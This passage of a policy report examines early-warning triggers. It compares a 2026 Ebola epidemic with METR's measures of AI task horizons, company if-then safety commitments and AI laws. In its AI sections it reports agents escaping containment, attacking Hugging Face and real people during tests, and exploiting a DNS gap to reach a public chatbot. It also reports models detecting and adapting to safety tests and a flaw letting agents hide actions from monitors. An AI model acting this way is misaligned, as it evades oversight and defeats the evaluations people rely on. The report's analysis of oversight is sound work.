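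Uganda also closed its border with the DRC in late May, against the advice of the WHO, which warns that closures push travellers onto unmonitored routes. Nobody has shown whether the closure helped. Uganda's task was much easier in any case, because its patients arrived a few at a time in a peaceful capital, just as laboratories identified the disease.

### Late detection, conflict, vaccines and money

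Proposed explanations for the epidemic include late detection, armed conflict, the lack of a vaccine and cuts to foreign aid. Comparing it with other Ebola outbreaks helps to separate the effects of these factors.

| Outbreak | Vaccine shown to work on the virus | Serious conflict | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, 2012 (Bundibugyo) | No | Little | 59 |
| Eastern DRC, 2018–2020 | Yes | Yes | About 3,500 |
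| Kasaï, DRC, 2025 | Yes | No | 64 |
| Uganda, 2026 (Bundibugyo) | No | No | 20 |
| Eastern DRC, 2026 (Bundibugyo) | No | Yes | 11,613 by 17 November |

The two Bundibugyo outbreaks in calmer places stayed small without a vaccine, so the lack of one cannot alone explain the size of this epidemic. The other large epidemic, in 2018–2020, occurred in the same conflict zone, but health workers vaccinated over 300,000 people there, and it had less than a third as many cases in almost two years as the current one had in six months. A vaccine therefore probably matters most where responders cannot trace contacts safely. The comparison is imperfect because officials declared the earlier epidemic after about 26 suspected cases and this one after 246.

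The CDC's model comes closer to showing the effect of late detection alone. In the model, each patient infects about 2.5 others without intervention, so responders have to prevent more than 60% of infections to make the epidemic shrink. Mooring and colleagues varied the share of patients that health workers isolated starting on 24 May. Assuming 50 deaths by that date, the epidemic passed 20,000 cases within three months in 65% of simulations with 20% of patients isolated, 17% with half isolated, and 1% with 70% isolated.

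Mooring and colleagues then kept isolation at 70% and varied the number of deaths at the start. The chance of at least 10,000 cases was 6% with 50 deaths and 42% with 200, so starting two doublings later made an outbreak of that size about seven times as likely. They concluded that the poor outlook came mainly from the outbreak's size at confirmation, not from an unusually contagious virus. Their evidence on contagiousness is weak, though, because the model's estimate was largely the value they had put in.

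Conflict has done more to keep the epidemic going. Fighting around Bunia limited where teams could travel and how they moved samples, so it probably delayed detection too. Distrust added to the danger. In about the first week of July, attackers burned a treatment centre in Ituri province, killing two people and causing patients to flee, according to Global Issues' *Taking the world’s temperature* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks to 17 November happened outside treatment centres, and calls insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

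Even so, the epidemic stopped doubling. From late August to mid-November the DRC confirmed roughly 500 new cases a week, which means each patient was infecting about one other person. If each would otherwise have infected 2.5 people, as the model estimated, health workers and cautious families were preventing about 60% of infections. Limited testing could also have held the count down.

The vaccine gap will take longer to close. Laboratories had little reason to develop products for a virus that had caused only two small outbreaks. A trial of two treatments began in July. WHO experts recommended prioritising Ervebo, the licensed Ebola vaccine, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026), but it is unknown whether Ervebo protects people against Bundibugyo virus. *An imported case of Bundibugyo virus infection, France, June 2026* (Mailhe, Pannetier and colleagues,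 2026) describes a doctor who caught the virus after being vaccinated against Ebola, but one case cannot show how much protection a vaccine gives.

Tedros has argued that the epidemic makes it urgent to finish the Pandemic Agreement, according to Euronews' *Recent virus outbreaks show urgent need to complete pandemic treaty* (2026). The agreement's annex might have done little in this epidemic, because there was no proven vaccine to share and scientists published the first genomes within days of confirmation.

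The evidence on funding cuts is thinnest. The United States closed its aid agency in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026. These changes may well have left fewer people looking for outbreaks and slowed the response. But the DRC ended the Kasaï outbreak within three months in late 2025, after the aid cuts had begun, and Bunia's standard test would have missed Bundibugyo virus even before the cuts.

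### Does a declaration mean failure?

In October 2026 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which had earlier called February 2020 a lost month, published a report on mpox. The panel's co-chair, Helen Clark, said that "preventable health emergencies are a sign of failure" and argued that by the time the WHO declares an emergency, it is too late for many people (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*).

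Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, had circulated in Africa for over 50 years before the WHO declared an emergency in 2022. Wealthy countries then vaccinated their own people, but the DRC received no vaccine. Signs of a new, sexually transmitted variant appeared there in 2023, but the WHO did not declare a second emergency until August 2024. Clark and the report's author, Els Torreele, want governments to spend steadily on local health care, community reporting and research into neglected diseases.

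The Ebola epidemic supports much of this. The WHO could hardly have declared the emergency faster after confirmation, yet the outbreak was already too large to control easily. As with mpox, scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus for years, but it had received little attention. There was no proven vaccine, and the laboratory in Bunia had no test that could detect the virus.

Better community reporting would have solved only part of the problem, however. Somebody reported the deaths in Mongbwalu and a laboratory tested samples, but it had the wrong test. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, found four other clusters of Ebola-like illness in the region in March and April. Investigators responded to each, initial tests were negative, and nobody published a cause. Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that these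 clusters belonged to the epidemic, but they note that the region often has undiagnosed clusters and that the 2026 outbreak differed only because cases kept growing.

Acting before a declaration would therefore mean many false alarms, but each would be cheap. Suppose a full investigation of a cluster, including genetic sequencing, costs $1 million. Under the cost-benefit rule, it is worthwhile if the chance of averting a $518 million response is above about 0.2%, even before counting lives saved.

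The WHO has since recommended something close to such a trigger. Its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) tells the DRC's neighbours to treat any cluster of unexplained deaths as a health emergency and investigate it within 24 hours. In Mongbwalu, the investigation that led to confirmation came eight days after the alert. Investigating a week sooner would have made the outbreak about a third smaller at confirmation, if the right test had been available.

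Clark's description fits the DRC better than Uganda, which was covered by the same declaration and contained its outbreak. Torreele accepts that the WHO still needs to announce when an outbreak is out of control. If governments see a declaration as a judgment that they have failed, they will have another reason to hide outbreaks, as many did before the 2005 regulations.

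## Measuring the growth of AI capabilities since 2023

The laboratory in Bunia missed Ebola in May 2026 because it had the wrong test. People who monitor frontier AI for danger have a harder version of this problem, because they must choose what to measure before anyone knows what form serious harm might take. The main candidates are the computing power that developers use for training, the length of the tasks that models can complete, results on tests for dangerous capabilities, reports of incidents, and the share of AI research that AI does.

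### Possible early-warning signals

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is the earliest sign of growing capabilities, because a developer needs chips and data centres before it can start. It is also fairly easy to count, as CFC output was. But it has become a less complete guide to what a model can do, because it leaves out work done after the initial training. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from this later work. Developers refine a model for specific tasks, for example, or let it use more computing power while it works on an answer.

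Tests for dangerous capabilities come closer to measuring a threat. Testers check, for instance, whether a model can break into computer systems or help a novice make a biological weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

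Incident reports are harder to dismiss than test scores, but they usually come later. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, and that by October it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring. Other organisations had similar incidents during testing. A rising count of incidents could reflect more dangerous models, more people using them or more honest reporting.

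The share of AI research done by AI matters because it could change the doubling time. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a trigger calculated from last year's growth will be too high. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, published a study of this effect at the AI developer Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the study's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there.

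### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time it takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR uses experts' estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

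METR then gives the model the same tasks, with six independent runs at each. A computer can score the results automatically, but reviewers also check for runs in which the model exploited a loophole instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, H is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%. If H is four hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

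A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model succeeds about half the time on tasks at its horizon, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the task, and an employee who already knew the project would often be faster.

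### From one hour to 27 hours

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check. The table shows some earlier measurements.

| Date of METR's estimate | Model | Time horizon | Tasks |
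|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour | Original set of 170 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | Original set |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Original set |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Enlarged set of 228 |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | Newer, harder tasks |

The first and last of these figures come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them mixes progress in the models with changes in the test. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean doubling every 4.2 months, which is slower than METR's own estimate. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Its estimates for existing models then changed, which METR (2026) attributed mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

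Even within one set of tasks, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of METR's trend than on growth since 2025.

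The growth rate seems more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic timing error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's growth rate, that would shift the date on which models reach a given horizon by about four months either way. The blogger could not test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time.

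### What a year's delay means for AI

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold during a one-year delay (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10) and about a hundredfold during a two-year delay. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach about 270 hours after one year, or nearly seven working weeks, and about 2,700 hours after two, or more than a working year. With the slower doubling time of 4.2 months, the two-year rise would be about fiftyfold.

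Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place before models can complete month-long tasks of about 160 working hours. If passing and enforcing a law takes two years, the trigger formula implies that the government has to start when the horizon is about 1.6 hours, a level that GPT-5 had already passed in August 2025. If it takes one year, the trigger is 16 hours, which the best public models have also passed. If the current horizon is 27 hours, about nine months remain before models reach 160 hours.

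These calculations assume that growth continues at the same rate. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, although a coming slowdown would not be visible in early data. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

### Why the time horizon does not measure harm

The choice of 160 hours in that example was arbitrary, which is the most serious problem with using time horizons as a trigger. Nobody knows what time horizon would be intolerable, whereas hospital managers know how many beds they have. The same skill can let a model repair a security flaw or exploit it, and the damage depends on who uses the model, what safeguards it has and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A tenfold rise in the horizon could therefore increase harm by much less or much more than tenfold. Lewis (2026) argues in *General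 capability* that no existing measure of AI has a true scale, on which each extra unit always represents the same improvement. If so, whether AI capability is growing exponentially depends on the choice of measure.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. The November update added tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and so train models on them.

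In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's test results with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the extrapolated horizons from other benchmarks, so the comparison does not directly test METR's measurements. A 33-fold gap is also only about five doublings, so real work would be about a year and a half behind the tests if both grew at METR's rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

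Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced. Kapoor et al. still take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and want better measurements partly to get early warning of it.

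Their argument is convincing for effects that depend on hospitals, firms or courts changing how they work, but less reassuring about misuse and accidents. A criminal who uses a model to break into a network doesn't need a regulator's approval or a reorganised workplace, and the agents in AISI's incident reached real people without any wider adoption of AI. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a broad range of defences and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

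### How the signal can fail

When a model completes nearly every task in a test set, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the longest tasks in the set, so METR has to extrapolate. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. At 3.6 months per doubling, that range spans 13 months of progress.

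Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing the Opus 4.6 result, she thought this was far too cautious, but the best figure in November was 27 hours. Her first prediction may have been better than she thought, or the newer tasks may have been harder. Harder tasks also take a lot of work to make. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and that total doubles whenever the tasks double in length.

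A second weakness is that models can recognise a test. They may then behave better than they would in ordinary use, or conceal what they can do, which makes reassuring results harder to trust. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). More realistic tests can help, since inconsistent data or tool responses may reveal to a model that it is being tested. But realistic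 tests also carry risks, as AISI found when it gave its agents internet access.

Developers also hold most of the data. METR's regular estimates cover public models, and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so outsiders may learn about a capability long after its developer does. A company that opens its records to an evaluator can still limit what the public sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did not want to help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check them against the removed evidence. METR thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

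### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues aim to clarify the existing evidence and its gaps, and do not recommend a policy.

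Governments have reason to be cautious about regulating early, because an ineffective rule can survive for years once companies have built their procedures around it, and officials may believe they have dealt with the danger. This favours early measures that a government can revise or withdraw, such as requirements to report incidents or give evaluators access.

Waiting, however, is worthwhile only if it brings better information. With AI, delay may bring more incidents to study, but it may also bring models that score too high on existing tests for those tests to measure further progress, and that identify more of the new tests as tests. An annual review is also slow for something that grows tenfold in a year. Governments that want to learn by waiting therefore have to fund harder tests and secure access to developers' data in the meantime.

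## Preset triggers for frontier AI in company policies and laws since 2023

Tests for dangerous capabilities are useful only if somebody acts on the results. Since 2023, AI developers have tried to decide in advance how to respond by making if-then commitments. Under these, a developer whose model shows a stated capability must apply stated safeguards or stop. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

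### Karnofsky's worked example

Karnofsky's example is a model that can replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make these weapons, and very few of them want to, but such a model could advise anyone with access to it.

He calls the dangerous capability a tripwire and defines it by what an imagined attacker could do with a model's help. The attacker has a college education but no relevant expertise, and can spend perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

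Nobody can safely run the most direct test, which would be to give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare their results with those of a group that had no model. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to carry out the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless microbe, or have a human expert play the part of the model to find out where advice helps most. These studies are slow and expensive, so developers mostly ask models questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding an attack, so a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but doing well doesn't establish that a model has crossed it.

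Once a model has crossed the tripwire, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should neither release nor keep the model. In practice, it would have to pause development when tests showed a model getting close to the tripwire.

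Karnofsky calls the margin between the trigger and the dangerous level of capability a buffer. If a capability grew as fast as METR's time horizon and safeguards took a year to build, developers would have to start building them when the capability was at about a tenth of the dangerous level. Nobody has a comparable scale for weapons advice, so developers choose the buffer by judgement.

The approach appealed to people who disagreed about the danger, because anyone who thought the capability was decades away could accept a commitment that would require little more than testing until then. But Karnofsky warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models. He hoped governments could start turning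 proven commitments into law within about two years.

### How the commitments spread

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. METR had counted twelve frameworks by the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of the features the frameworks share.

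The conditions varied in strictness. Under the first version of OpenAI's policy, staff scored each model's risk after safeguards. The company could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Google DeepMind's policy described dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards, but left staff to match them case by case. If safeguards were not ready in time, the company would put the model on hold "or implement additional protocols".

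Under its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in 2025, OpenAI does not release a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical capability requires safeguards during development too. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice. So the company measures the trigger, interprets it and decides how to respond. American banks also report their own capital ratios, but an outside regulator enforces the consequences.

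The commitments worked when they were easy enough to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and filters. OpenAI did much the same with an agent two months later. Even so, about a week before the Opus 4 release, Anthropic had loosened its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders.

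### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a much more conditional one.

| Situation | Policy in 2023 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses or delays until they are | Anthropic delays if it believes it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
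| Rivals are less careful | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency | Rivals' conduct is an ordinary part of the decision |
| The strongest safeguards | Anthropic must meet them by itself | Anthropic recommends them for the whole industry |

The new policy also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that test results had become ambiguous. Its models now passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies with volunteers took so long that more capable models had appeared by the time they finished. The second reason was that governments had become less willing to regulate, and the third was that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's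 chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead.

Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he welcomed the new reports but worried that danger could now rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. Others argue more broadly that safety advocates should have put less effort into company promises and more into laws that slow development directly. Defenders of if-then commitments reply that proposals for an outright pause have achieved even less, while testing models and matching safeguards to the results has changed what companies do and shaped several laws.

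Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious. If one careful developer stops and three others continue, the danger arrives at almost the same time, and the careful developer has less influence over it. The argument about ambiguous tests is weaker, because Karnofsky's buffer was meant for that situation, and in May 2025 Anthropic had treated the same kind of ambiguity as a reason to act. By 2026, acting on it could have meant stopping, which would have been a far greater sacrifice than adding filters. The 2023 promise had bound the company only as long as its leaders wanted to keep it.

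### OpenAI's first pause, August 2026

OpenAI still had rules that could require it to hold back a model, and a model's failures soon tested them. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

In a more serious incident the same month, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment while the company was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of the company's research systems and of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack the firm. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

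OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited both developments. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

This pause depended more on OpenAI's discretion than on any preset rule. The 2025 framework required staff to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but in August OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra, and some training continued under its strictest controls. No threshold covered the Hugging Face attack because it was an incident rather than a capability score. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described the safeguards it would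 need. Because OpenAI presented the designation and the safeguards together, the threshold alone never forced a halt.

Before work resumed, OpenAI isolated risky training more strictly from the internet, extended its monitoring and introduced a preset trigger for pausing work. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This default is important because uncertainty now leads to a pause instead of more discussion. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

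### The second pause, September 2026

The new arrangements failed their first known test about a month later. On 20 September, an agent in training was searching an offline copy of the web for information about a person. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used that gap to reach a public chatbot.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rule, staff who could not dismiss the alert should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the escape.

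OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. No published rule required this wider pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, so outside pressure may have contributed.

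OpenAI did set conditions for restarting. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then attack its own systems to look for others. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI abandoned the run in which the escape happened and planned a new one.

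Two further changes concern the speed of the response. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it described a full safety case as an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That system would have helped in September once somebody gave the order, but it does not shorten the time people take to give one.

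OpenAI alone judged whether it had met its conditions. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a review from earlier in the year in which they found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

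The September pause also lasted only eleven days. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 7% in that time, so even a complete stop would set a developer back little against its competitors. The pause does not show that OpenAI would accept one lasting a year. A company also did not need a written promise to pause briefly. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how Anthropic, months after dropping its pledge, paused non-essential training because its own models had escaped from test environments.

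A longer pause would probably need other developers to join. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, but TechSpot reports that their calls helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. President Donald Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Legal triggers adopted by December 2026

Governments have mostly chosen triggers that are easier to measure than dangerous capabilities.

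| Law or plan | Trigger | Who measures it | What must follow | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the European Commission | Developer, checked by the Commission | Risk assessment, testing, security, incident reports | Yes, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Published safety framework, incident reports | No |
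| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | Much the same as California's | Developer | Much the same, with faster reports | No |
| China's national emergency plan | An incident, graded by severity | Public authorities | Emergency response by government | Not by itself |

The European rules for the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that a model at that level poses a systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

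Compute is easy to measure early but is a poor measure of danger. If compute kept growing at its recent rate, a developer at the European threshold would reach the Californian one in about a year and a half, whether or not its models had become dangerous. Compute thresholds work best as a simple way to decide which companies must run better tests of danger.

After that, the European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It cannot stop a company from training a model in California. A voluntary code of practice comes closest to an if-then commitment backed by a regulator. Most leading American developers have signed it, but Meta has not. Companies that sign must define unacceptable levels of risk in advance and not proceed with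 a model that exceeds them. They must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model disrupts critical infrastructure.

California's law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that sets out their capability thresholds and the resulting safeguards, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI addresses these legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and has a separate framework of its own that does not depend on compute thresholds.

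SB 53 requires a company to follow its current framework but lets the company replace it with a weaker one, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gap limits how far a framework can serve as a precommitment. The rules would have allowed Anthropic's February revision, because the company explained it.

New York came closer to a law that could block a model's release. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

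China revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 and named AI among the risks that officials should prepare for. The plan grades emergencies in four levels by severity and assigns responsibility for responding, so it takes effect once something has gone wrong. It sets no compute or capability threshold. Separately, since 2023, providers have had to pass a security assessment and register before launching a public chatbot, which allows regulators to block it. Those assessments deal largely with the content a model produces, and they do not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

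The United States has no equivalent federal trigger. A federal review of new models began to take shape in August 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes it as voluntary and says officials had not published the details. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework relied on the idea of sufficient national risk without defining it.

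### Who would have to prove what

Two American proposals from autumn 2026 would let the federal government stop a model, but they require very different amounts of proof. Neither had become law by early December.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and prohibit systems with listed "precursor" traits. The government would only have to show that a system had such a trait, not that harm was imminent. This makes it easy to act early but also makes false alarms likely. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If that is right, existing technology already meets the trigger, which would not distinguish a rising danger from an ordinary product. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI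 that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web.

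The word "imminent" could matter more than the need to go to court. Suppose holding back a model for three months costs $10 billion and would avert a $1 trillion loss if the danger is real. Under the cost-benefit rule, the delay is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, but a judge is unlikely to call a 1% risk an imminent catastrophe. Officials would also need evidence that comes mostly from the developer and is hardest to interpret when a model is near a threshold. A court order issued only once the evidence was clear could still keep a model off the market, but it could not recover weights that somebody had already stolen or undo what an agent had done during training.

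## What the historical cases can and cannot teach about AI oversight

The Sanders bill and Anthropic's draft would require very different amounts of proof before the American government could stop a model. Both sides of that argument can cite a precedent. The history of tobacco regulation suggests that people die when governments wait for proof, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination suggests that haste can also kill. Other writers use past cases as blueprints for AI policy, proposing bank-style safety buffers or treaties drafted in advance. How much weight a government should give these arguments depends on what a comparison with the past can establish.

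### What an analogy can establish

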